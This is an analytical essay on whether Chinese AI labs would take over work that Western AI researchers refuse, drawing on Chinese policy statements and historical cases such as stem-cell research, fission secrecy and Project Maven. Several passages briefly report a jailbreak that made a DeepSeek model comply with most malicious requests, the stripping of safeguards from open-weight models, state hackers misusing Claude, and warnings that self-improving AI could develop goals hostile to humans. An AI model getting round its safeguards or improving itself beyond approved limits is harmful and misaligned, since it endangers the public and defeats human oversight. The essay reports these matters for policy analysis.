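Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology that can make many industries more productive, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Their main programme is AI Plus, which China's cabinet, the State Council, set out in August 2025. Its targets are 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026).

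These targets measure how widely people use AI, not how good it is. A factory that uses a model to spot faulty parts counts towards them even if the model is a year behind the frontier. A government that cares mainly about adoption would lose little if American labs stopped building better models, and would have no strong reason to spend scarce chips on building them itself.

Robots are another priority. Chan says "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls machines in the physical world, features heavily in the latest Five-Year Plan and is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. This draws on China's strength in manufacturing.

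It is hard to know how much of this is a real preference. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a growing argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models are not the best route to an AI-driven future, and calls it "self-serving". China can't buy enough chips, so it has a reason to say it doesn't need them. If the preference comes from the shortage, it could change once Huawei makes more chips. But some Chinese thinkers seem to believe the argument. In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di expects America's "AI bubble" to burst and thinks China's industry is more resilient.

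Chinese spending on AI fits the official account. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures. Alibaba is only one company, and it can't freely buy the chips that the American companies are buying. Still, a state determined to be first to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would probably have secured more money for its leading AI companies.

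### Companies with larger ambitions

The founders of some Chinese labs have always wanted more than adoption. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said in interviews since 2023 that AGI is the company's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech in Hangzhou in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* treats the speech as a sign of a shift in China's approach, and says the speech sent Alibaba's shares to historic levels. The market's response gives other chief executives a reason to talk about superintelligence whether or not they plan to build it.

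Tencent's hiring of Yao Shunyu from OpenAI also supports this, though less clearly than it first seems. He told a Tencent event that he personally wanted to see a lasting organisation devoted to AGI in China, according to CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). But he also said that the way forward in China was smaller models that do basic tasks more consistently. Tencent had wanted him partly for agents in WeChat, so it may be paying for better products, with his longer-term ambition incidental to the hire.

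CNBC suggests that Chinese companies import the American vision of AI when they hire people from Silicon Valley. If so, their ambitions depend partly on what American labs do. If American labs stopped pursuing AGI, fewer people would return to China with plans to build it, although those who have already returned would still have those plans.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) gives the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not what might come after it. That seems roughly right, though Alibaba is an exception, at least in its speeches. Chinese executives have also disagreed about timing. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, while Elon Musk was predicting 2026.

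### Limits on release and on job losses

Chinese companies' models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, although Hajdari notes that the rules don't cover changes made afterwards. Much of the review is about politics, since the rules require output to reflect "core socialist values". The 2023 regulation behind it also exempts systems that a developer doesn't offer to the public in China. A lab could therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without this review.

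Workers also have some protection. A Beijing company replaced an employee called Liu with an automated system, and in 2025 a court ruled that this was not a valid reason for dismissal. The court said the company should first have tried to renegotiate the contract, retrain Liu or find Liu another post. The city's labour bureau then published the ruling as a model for similar disputes. Scanlon connects this to the Party's fear of unrest. The Party offers rising living standards in exchange for single-party rule, and youth unemployment was still 16.9% in March 2026.

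Officials have already slowed one product for this reason. After taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's driverless taxis in 2024, the authorities approved no new vehicles or expansion into more cities for several months. A single unnamed industry representative also told Scanlon that Meituan, the food delivery company, had limited its delivery vehicles under official pressure to protect couriers' jobs.

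All of these restraints apply to the use of AI. They could slow the adoption that Beijing says it wants, but would do almost nothing to stop a lab from training a stronger model. China would need a different kind of rule to hold back the work that Western researchers refuse. One may be coming, because Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a general AI law.

### How much safety work is there in China?

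Chinese companies have made some of the same promises as American ones. In May 2024 Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below a limit they had set. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary domestic commitments on testing and safety teams.

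Leading Chinese scientists have gone further than the companies. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed a statement in Beijing with Western researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. It proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum there in July 2026 that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of human extinction had always existed, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). His views are mainstream enough that People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue with him about superintelligence that January. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* included an interview under the subheading "Better slow than sorry",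 although the newspaper added that the views weren't necessarily its own.

In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as only the journal's opinion. But the warning makes it harder to argue that the Chinese leadership has never heard of the danger that worries many Western refusers.

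China also talks to the United States about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Xi and Trump in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, says the status of both is unclear. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

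Xi also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, with 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Hajdari reports no major Western democracy joined. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, which suggests the organisation is more about access to AI than limiting it. It could hardly make frontier labs slow down, since neither the United States nor Britain is a member.

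Critics say Chinese labs do less safety work than American ones. Hajdari cites industry observers who think many of the labs lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability instead. Some firmer evidence supports this. In September 2025 CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) on one of DeepSeek's models, which then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models it tested complied with 8%. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants AI development to slow, graded seven companies in the summer of 2025 and gave its only two Fs to Zhipu and DeepSeek. Its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic.

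The grades probably exaggerate the difference, because they depend heavily on companies' published policies, and Chinese companies are guided more by regulators than by voluntary policies. CAISI's result is harder to dismiss. Publishing the weights adds to the problem, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards with more training.

This matters because the absorption share measures only how much progress Chinese labs supply. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that they replaced 22% of the progress lost over two years. Someone worried about misuse might think that each month of this progress did more harm than a month of the American progress it replaced, because it came with weaker safeguards and open weights. The refusal could still be worthwhile, since the world's best model would be far less advanced than it would otherwise have been, but the case for it would be weaker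 than the percentage alone suggests.

### Which refused work would China want?

#### Automated AI research

Chinese labs already want AI that helps build its successors. Luo Fuli, who leads model development at Xiaomi, told policymakers and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that there was already an "actionable path" to it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Yao Shunyu has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

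Chinese labs have their own reasons to want this work, such as getting more out of each chip, so they would want it whether or not Western researchers refused it. If they ended up leading in this area, it would be because they overtook Western researchers, not because they took up the work in response to a refusal.

But this is also the work that Chinese authorities might be most willing to restrict. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, opposes general limits on development but would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals. A self-improving model might eventually do both. At the same event, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that developers might not know in advance when a model would go beyond the limits they had set (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). A rule that applied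 only after a model had exceeded those limits could come too late.

#### Superintelligence

State demand for superintelligence looks weak at present, and company demand is uneven. Both depend more on what the West does than demand for automated research does. Alibaba's executives talk about superintelligence in an industry where OpenAI and Anthropic have made it the goal, and Chinese officials have to consider what America might do with it. If American labs stopped pursuing it because their researchers thought it too dangerous, Chinese labs would have less reason to fear falling behind, but also a better chance of building it first. The evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger.

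#### Weapons and surveillance

The Chinese state wants military and surveillance AI regardless of what Western researchers do. Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for defence and attack. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligent" warfare. Companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime were selling surveillance systems to the police years before anyone at DeepMind discussed a strike.

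In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for intelligence work on Meta's open-weight model Llama. They could download the model whether or not any American refused work. Someone who wants to avoid helping the Chinese military therefore has at least as much reason to worry about what her employer publishes as about who might replace her.

A refusal to work on the Pentagon's systems could still affect Chinese demand indirectly, because each military watches the other. If American forces had worse AI, Chinese commanders might feel less urgency, or they might see an advantage worth pressing. But either reaction would require the refusal to leave American forces with noticeably worse tools, and other American suppliers would probably prevent that.

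#### Hazardous biology and hacking

Almost no customers of Chinese companies want a model that can help design a pathogen, and a company that supplied one would be in serious trouble with the Chinese government. Western researchers who refused to build such abilities deliberately would therefore leave no unmet commercial demand. Secret state demand is possible, because the US State Department has for years questioned whether China fully complies with the treaty that bans biological weapons, but that demand wouldn't depend on what Western researchers choose to do.

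The greater danger is that models gain biological knowledge as a by-product of general ability. Early in 2025 Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in an Anthropic test of whether models would give out rare information about biological weapons, although he didn't think the model was dangerous yet. DeepSeek had failed to block an ability that it presumably hadn't set out to build.

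Hacking is different because intelligence agencies everywhere want the ability to do it. Here a refusal might reduce what the Chinese state can get. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group's choice of an American model suggests that it was better for the purpose than the Chinese ones, and Kimi K3's poor results at hacking also suggest this. If researchers at American labs refused to improve their models' hacking skills, Chinese agencies would have a weaker tool to misuse and copy. They would still want those skills, so they would have a stronger reason to pay a Chinese lab to develop them.

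#### Ordinary products

Western refusal would most clearly raise Chinese demand for ordinary product work. If an American company stopped improving its programming assistant or customer service agent, its customers would look elsewhere, and Chinese companies would gladly put staff and chips into winning them. So would rival American companies, which many Western customers would prefer. But Chinese models are cheap and many are free to download, so some of the business would go to China.

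This is full substitution, and it is most likely for the work that the fewest people would refuse on moral grounds. A researcher who declined to build a better shopping assistant could be fairly confident that someone else would build it, perhaps in Hangzhou, and would have little reason to mind.

### Would Beijing speed up or slow down?

Chinese officials have reacted angrily to American proposals for a slowdown, but those proposals asked for much more than that. Hajdari, writing soon after the employees' statement of July 2026, cites no official reply to it. The angry replies came in September, after Amodei's essay. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

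The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Two days later, Global Times published an article in which Chinese experts argued that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026).

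They had a point about the essay. It asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Almost any government would reject a plan for a rival to cut off its supplies. The reaction is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a strike at DeepMind or a joint refusal across the American labs, since neither would have to involve demands on China.

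The response to the next round of essays is more informative. On 30 November Amodei and Altman said their companies had already slowed some of their work. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At a forum in Hong Kong two days later, Gao Wen answered that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and said companies should have to report incidents.

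Gao and Gong's remarks suggest that a modest American slowdown wouldn't bring a Chinese one, though they advise the government rather than run it and had only two days to react. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, is much more optimistic. He calls the belief that China wouldn't slow down if America did "complete BS". His long experience of the Chinese industry gives his view some weight, but America hasn't yet slowed down noticeably, so the claim is untested.

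China's own worries about AI give it a reason to slow development even if it doesn't trust Americans. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that Beijing is more afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of AI escaping control. Leaders with that fear might well restrict what the public can do with AI while letting the labs continue their research.

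The chip controls suggest that Beijing speeds up under pressure. Chan says the American restrictions of 2022 and 2023 sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and made chip self-sufficiency a priority. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese-made chips had 41% by 2025. If pressure makes Beijing hurry, an American refusal might make it hurry less. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the controls took something away from China, while a refusal would give it a chance to lead. And since 2017, well before the current rivalry over language models, China has had a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

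Beijing would also have to believe that the refusal was real. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the companies calling for restraint were still buying compute, launching models and preparing to sell shares, and concludes that they wanted to protect their hold on the market. Researchers who gave up their salaries would be harder to dismiss as cynical. But Chinese officials have little view into American labs, and they might suspect that secret work was continuing. They would probably want to see a year or so without stronger American models before they changed course, so a shorter refusal would probably have little effect on Chinese policy.

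The earlier model of leaders and followers gives a rough idea of how much Beijing's reaction would matter in a longer refusal. In that model, Chinese labs would make up 22% of the refused progress after two years, assuming they could advance alone at 40% of the old American pace. If Beijing saw an opening and raised their speed by a quarter, to 50%, the share would rise to 31%. If it felt less pressure and let their speed fall by a quarter, to 30%, the share would be 14%. Even at the faster speed, more than two thirds of the refused progress would remain undone.

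## Has refused or restricted research moved to other countries before?

No refusal by AI researchers has been large enough to show how Chinese labs would respond. But scientists and companies have held back from research before, and governments have restricted it, so we can look at who did the work instead. The best-documented cases come from stem-cell research, human embryo editing, nuclear physics and military AI, though none of them closely resembles a strike across the American labs.

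### Stem cells after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers had to destroy embryos to get them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money to research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that a lab keeps growing. Scientists could still make new lines with private or state money, as long as they kept that work physically separate from anything federally funded.

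Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what happened next. They started with 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was a good comparison because it was an equally exciting American breakthrough from the same year, and Bush's policy didn't affect it. They counted the later papers that cited each core paper and noted whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. In simplified form, they calculated

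relative US output = (US stem-cell papers / foreign stem-cell papers) ÷ (US RNA papers / foreign RNA papers)

and looked at how it changed. Suppose American and foreign authors each wrote 100 papers in both fields before the policy. Afterwards each group writes 200 on RNA interference, and foreign authors also write 200 on stem cells, but American authors write only 82. Relative US output has then fallen from 1 to 0.41, a drop of 59%.

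That was the actual drop in 2002 and 2003. The drop was 51% in 2001, averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. A fairly mild restriction therefore seems to have held American work back a lot for about three years and somewhat for another three.

The drop in 2001 seems too early for the policy to have caused it, though. Bush announced the policy in August, and projects in this field took six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but researchers must have begun much of the work published in 2001 before then. Some of the gap may have come from a difference between the two fields unrelated to Bush, in which case the later figures are too high as well.

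American scientists' research recovered because they wanted to continue and found ways to do so. Output at 25 leading universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other researchers worked with colleagues abroad. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number by Americans alone fell further.

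### Did other countries gain?

This method can't answer that, because relative US output in the invented example would also be 0.41 if American authors had written 200 stem-cell papers and foreign authors 488. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) gives better evidence. It compares each country's share of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, published up to 2010, with its share of papers in two unrestricted fields.

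| Share of papers, about 1999–2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| China (one of the 34) | 6% | 11% | 13% |

Permissive countries gained share, mostly from countries such as Germany and Japan that had strict rules of their own, while the American share held up. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) also found that the American contribution stayed high throughout. This is compatible with the early fall that Furman and colleagues found, because scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. The totals for the decade therefore mostly reflect the years after the recovery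 began.

China's share of this research was only about half its share of the comparison fields, even though Chinese rules were permissive and there was a motive to take up the work. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people in China, India and Brazil called the field a strategic opportunity because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue it. Israel and Singapore each had 4% of the field, compared with 1% of other stem-cell research, probably partly because only a few labs knew how to isolate these cells in the late 1990s. The leading ones outside America were in Israel, Australia and Britain, and the Australians worked with a colleague in Singapore.

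The policy had a larger effect on making new cell lines, the work it targeted most directly. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that American scientists did less of this work after Bush's announcement and rebounded after 2005. In the meantime, they tended to do it with partners in countries with more permissive rules. Making new lines was less than a tenth of the field, so a shift abroad barely affected the totals.

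The stem-cell case resembles an AI refusal in only a few ways. Bush took away some of the money, but the scientists were still eager to work. In an AI refusal, the companies would still have the money and the chips, but the scientists would not want to help. A researcher who refuses to build a stronger model will not look for a partner in Shanghai to help build it. Donors could also fund a stem-cell lab, but few could fund a frontier training run. The speed of the American recovery is therefore a poor guide to how fast a lab could recover from a walkout.

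### He Jiankui and the edited babies

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it cheap and fairly easy to change an embryo's DNA. That March, scientists writing in Nature and Science called on their colleagues not to use it to make genetically modified babies. In December an international summit in Washington, co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly accepted it. The summit didn't object to laboratory research on embryos that wouldn't be implanted, and Chinese, British and American teams all did such research.

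In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. He had earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and worked at Stanford before returning to China. At first glance he fits the objection, because he came home and did what most Western scientists thought nobody should do.

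But no Chinese institution seems to have wanted the work. Chinese investigators said He Jiankui had organised and paid for the project himself and had forged the ethical approval. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it almost immediately, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China had banned implanting edited embryos in 2003, but the penalties were weak. In 2021 it made the practice a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, and in 2024 new ethical guidelines again ruled out clinical use.

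In this case, an individual broke a norm that China shared and then enforced, so it is weak evidence that China takes up research refused elsewhere. It is better evidence that a norm can fail even where the authorities support it. Prison may have deterred other scientists, but three children had already been born. Anyone who objects to such work happening even once would count that as a failure.

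He could do it with a small team because the equipment was cheap. A team like that could not secretly train a frontier model, but it could retrain an open-weight model for hacking. For refused work of that kind, the Chinese government's attitude matters less than whether it would find out in time to stop it.

Restrictions on embryo editing may yet push American work abroad. Since 2015 Congress has barred regulators from considering trials of the technique. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study it, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

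### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those could split other nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, wanted to keep the results from Nazi Germany. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to warn that physicists might need to stop publishing them. Weart describes what followed in *Scientists with a secret*.

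Joliot-Curie didn't answer, and in March his team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had found the same thing but agreed to delay their papers. Szilard's circle then cabled Paris a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

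Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and didn't expect everyone to keep to the agreement. He also thought nuclear power would come sooner than a bomb, and he needed credit for discoveries to raise money for it. In addition, an American press report had wrongly suggested that a laboratory in Washington had already announced his result. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

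The plan therefore failed because of an ally, without German physicists having to do anything, and an AI pledge could fail in the same way. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a prominent American had proposed it, rather than two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

A later attempt to hold back fission research worked. In June 1940, with France collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission, and a committee of physicists decided, without government involvement, which ones to hold back. According to APS News (2024), the editors of Physical Review feared that German scientists could use American research to build a bomb. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications their careers depended on, but the government committee he approached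 did almost nothing.

Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that it could serve in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but he agreed to. German scientists were capable rivals, but without access to this result they made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart says publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

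### What the silence told the Soviet Union

Secrecy about nuclear research also drew a Soviet physicist's attention to it. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, by then a soldier, looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had vanished. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start building one.

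Flerov's letter may not have changed much. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, considers spies more important. A British report that concluded a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, months before Flerov wrote. Nobody acted on it, partly because Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after information about German work arrived.

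The physicists who kept quiet about fission continued to work on it, and many of them helped build the bomb, so this was secrecy rather than refusal. The Soviet case is still relevant to how fast a follower can move by itself. By 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. They relied heavily on a paper published in Britain by Rudolf Peierls, who later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have gone on to build a bomb without espionage, but more slowly.

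Soviet physicists had the knowledge to work on a bomb before they had the state's full support. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project employed at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If Western physicists had refused to build one, the Soviet project would probably have stayed small for longer, because nobody would have proved that a bomb worked or used one on a city. That counts against the idea that a rival will always do the work if others refuse. The Soviet case applies less well to AI today, since American labs have already shown Chinese ones how useful strong models are.

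### Project Maven and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In military AI, other companies have quickly replaced the ones that refused. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google's staff protested, Google let its contract lapse in 2019, and Palantir took over the project. According to Lovely, Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using models from Anthropic, another American lab, in classified settings.

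Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to sign a deal with the Pentagon without guarantees that the military wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Trump administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously given only to companies tied to hostile governments. Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection signed agreements that allow "any lawful use".

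In May, Lovely wrote that the hacking skills of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model had made the government more dependent on the company than ever. But by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon expected to finish replacing the company within a year of the dispute.

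Anthropic's refusal lost it a contract and also led the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a different court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, because it found that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Both rulings stood at the time, so another company considering a refusal couldn't be sure that the law would protect it.

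All the substitutes were American, so these cases are almost no evidence about Chinese labs, but they are the best evidence of what happens when one company refuses and its rivals don't. They are weaker evidence about refusal by staff. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the uses that Anthropic had rejected, and over 600 at Google asked their chief executive to turn down all classified work. Both companies still made deals with the Pentagon, but the employees had only written letters. If they had stopped work at several companies at once, the Pentagon would have had fewer companies to turn to.

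### What decided who did the work

| | Cost of equipment | Who had the skills | Demand elsewhere | Shared norm | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Within a university's reach | A few labs at first | Strong in several countries | None, as national rules differed | Mostly Americans, with other money and foreign partners |
| Embryo editing | Low | Many labs | Little official demand | Broad, and China enforced it | One Chinese scientist |
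| Fission | Low for experiments, vast for a bomb | Physicists in several countries | Strong in wartime | Openness, which worked against secrecy | Americans first, then the Soviet Union |
| Military AI | Very high | Several American companies | The customer was American | None among the companies | Other American companies |

Famous cases are a biased sample, because historians have little to write about when scientists everywhere hold back from an experiment. The cases here therefore probably make restraint look less effective than it is.

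How quickly others can take up the work depends mostly on the resources it requires. A stem-cell lab could replace federal money with donations in about three years, and He Jiankui needed only a small team. The Soviet Union, which had excellent physicists and good spies, needed four years after Hiroshima and an enormous workforce to build its own bomb. Training a frontier model is much closer to building the bomb, because Chinese labs are short of chips. It may still be easier than the bomb was, because these labs already have the facilities to train large models and do so every year.

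China's expertise in AI, however, means that the stem-cell case probably understates what it could do now. China's weak share of early stem-cell research suggests that a permissive government and eager scientists are not enough when the experts are elsewhere. China already has the experts in AI, so a Chinese AI lab would begin in a far better position than a Chinese stem-cell lab did in 2001.

Demand and norms vary with the kind of work. Designing a pathogen is most like embryo editing, because governments broadly agree that nobody should do either. Training stronger general models is more like stem-cell research, where countries disagreed about whether the work was wrong. The places that gained most in stem-cell research had both the skills and a government that saw no reason to stop it.
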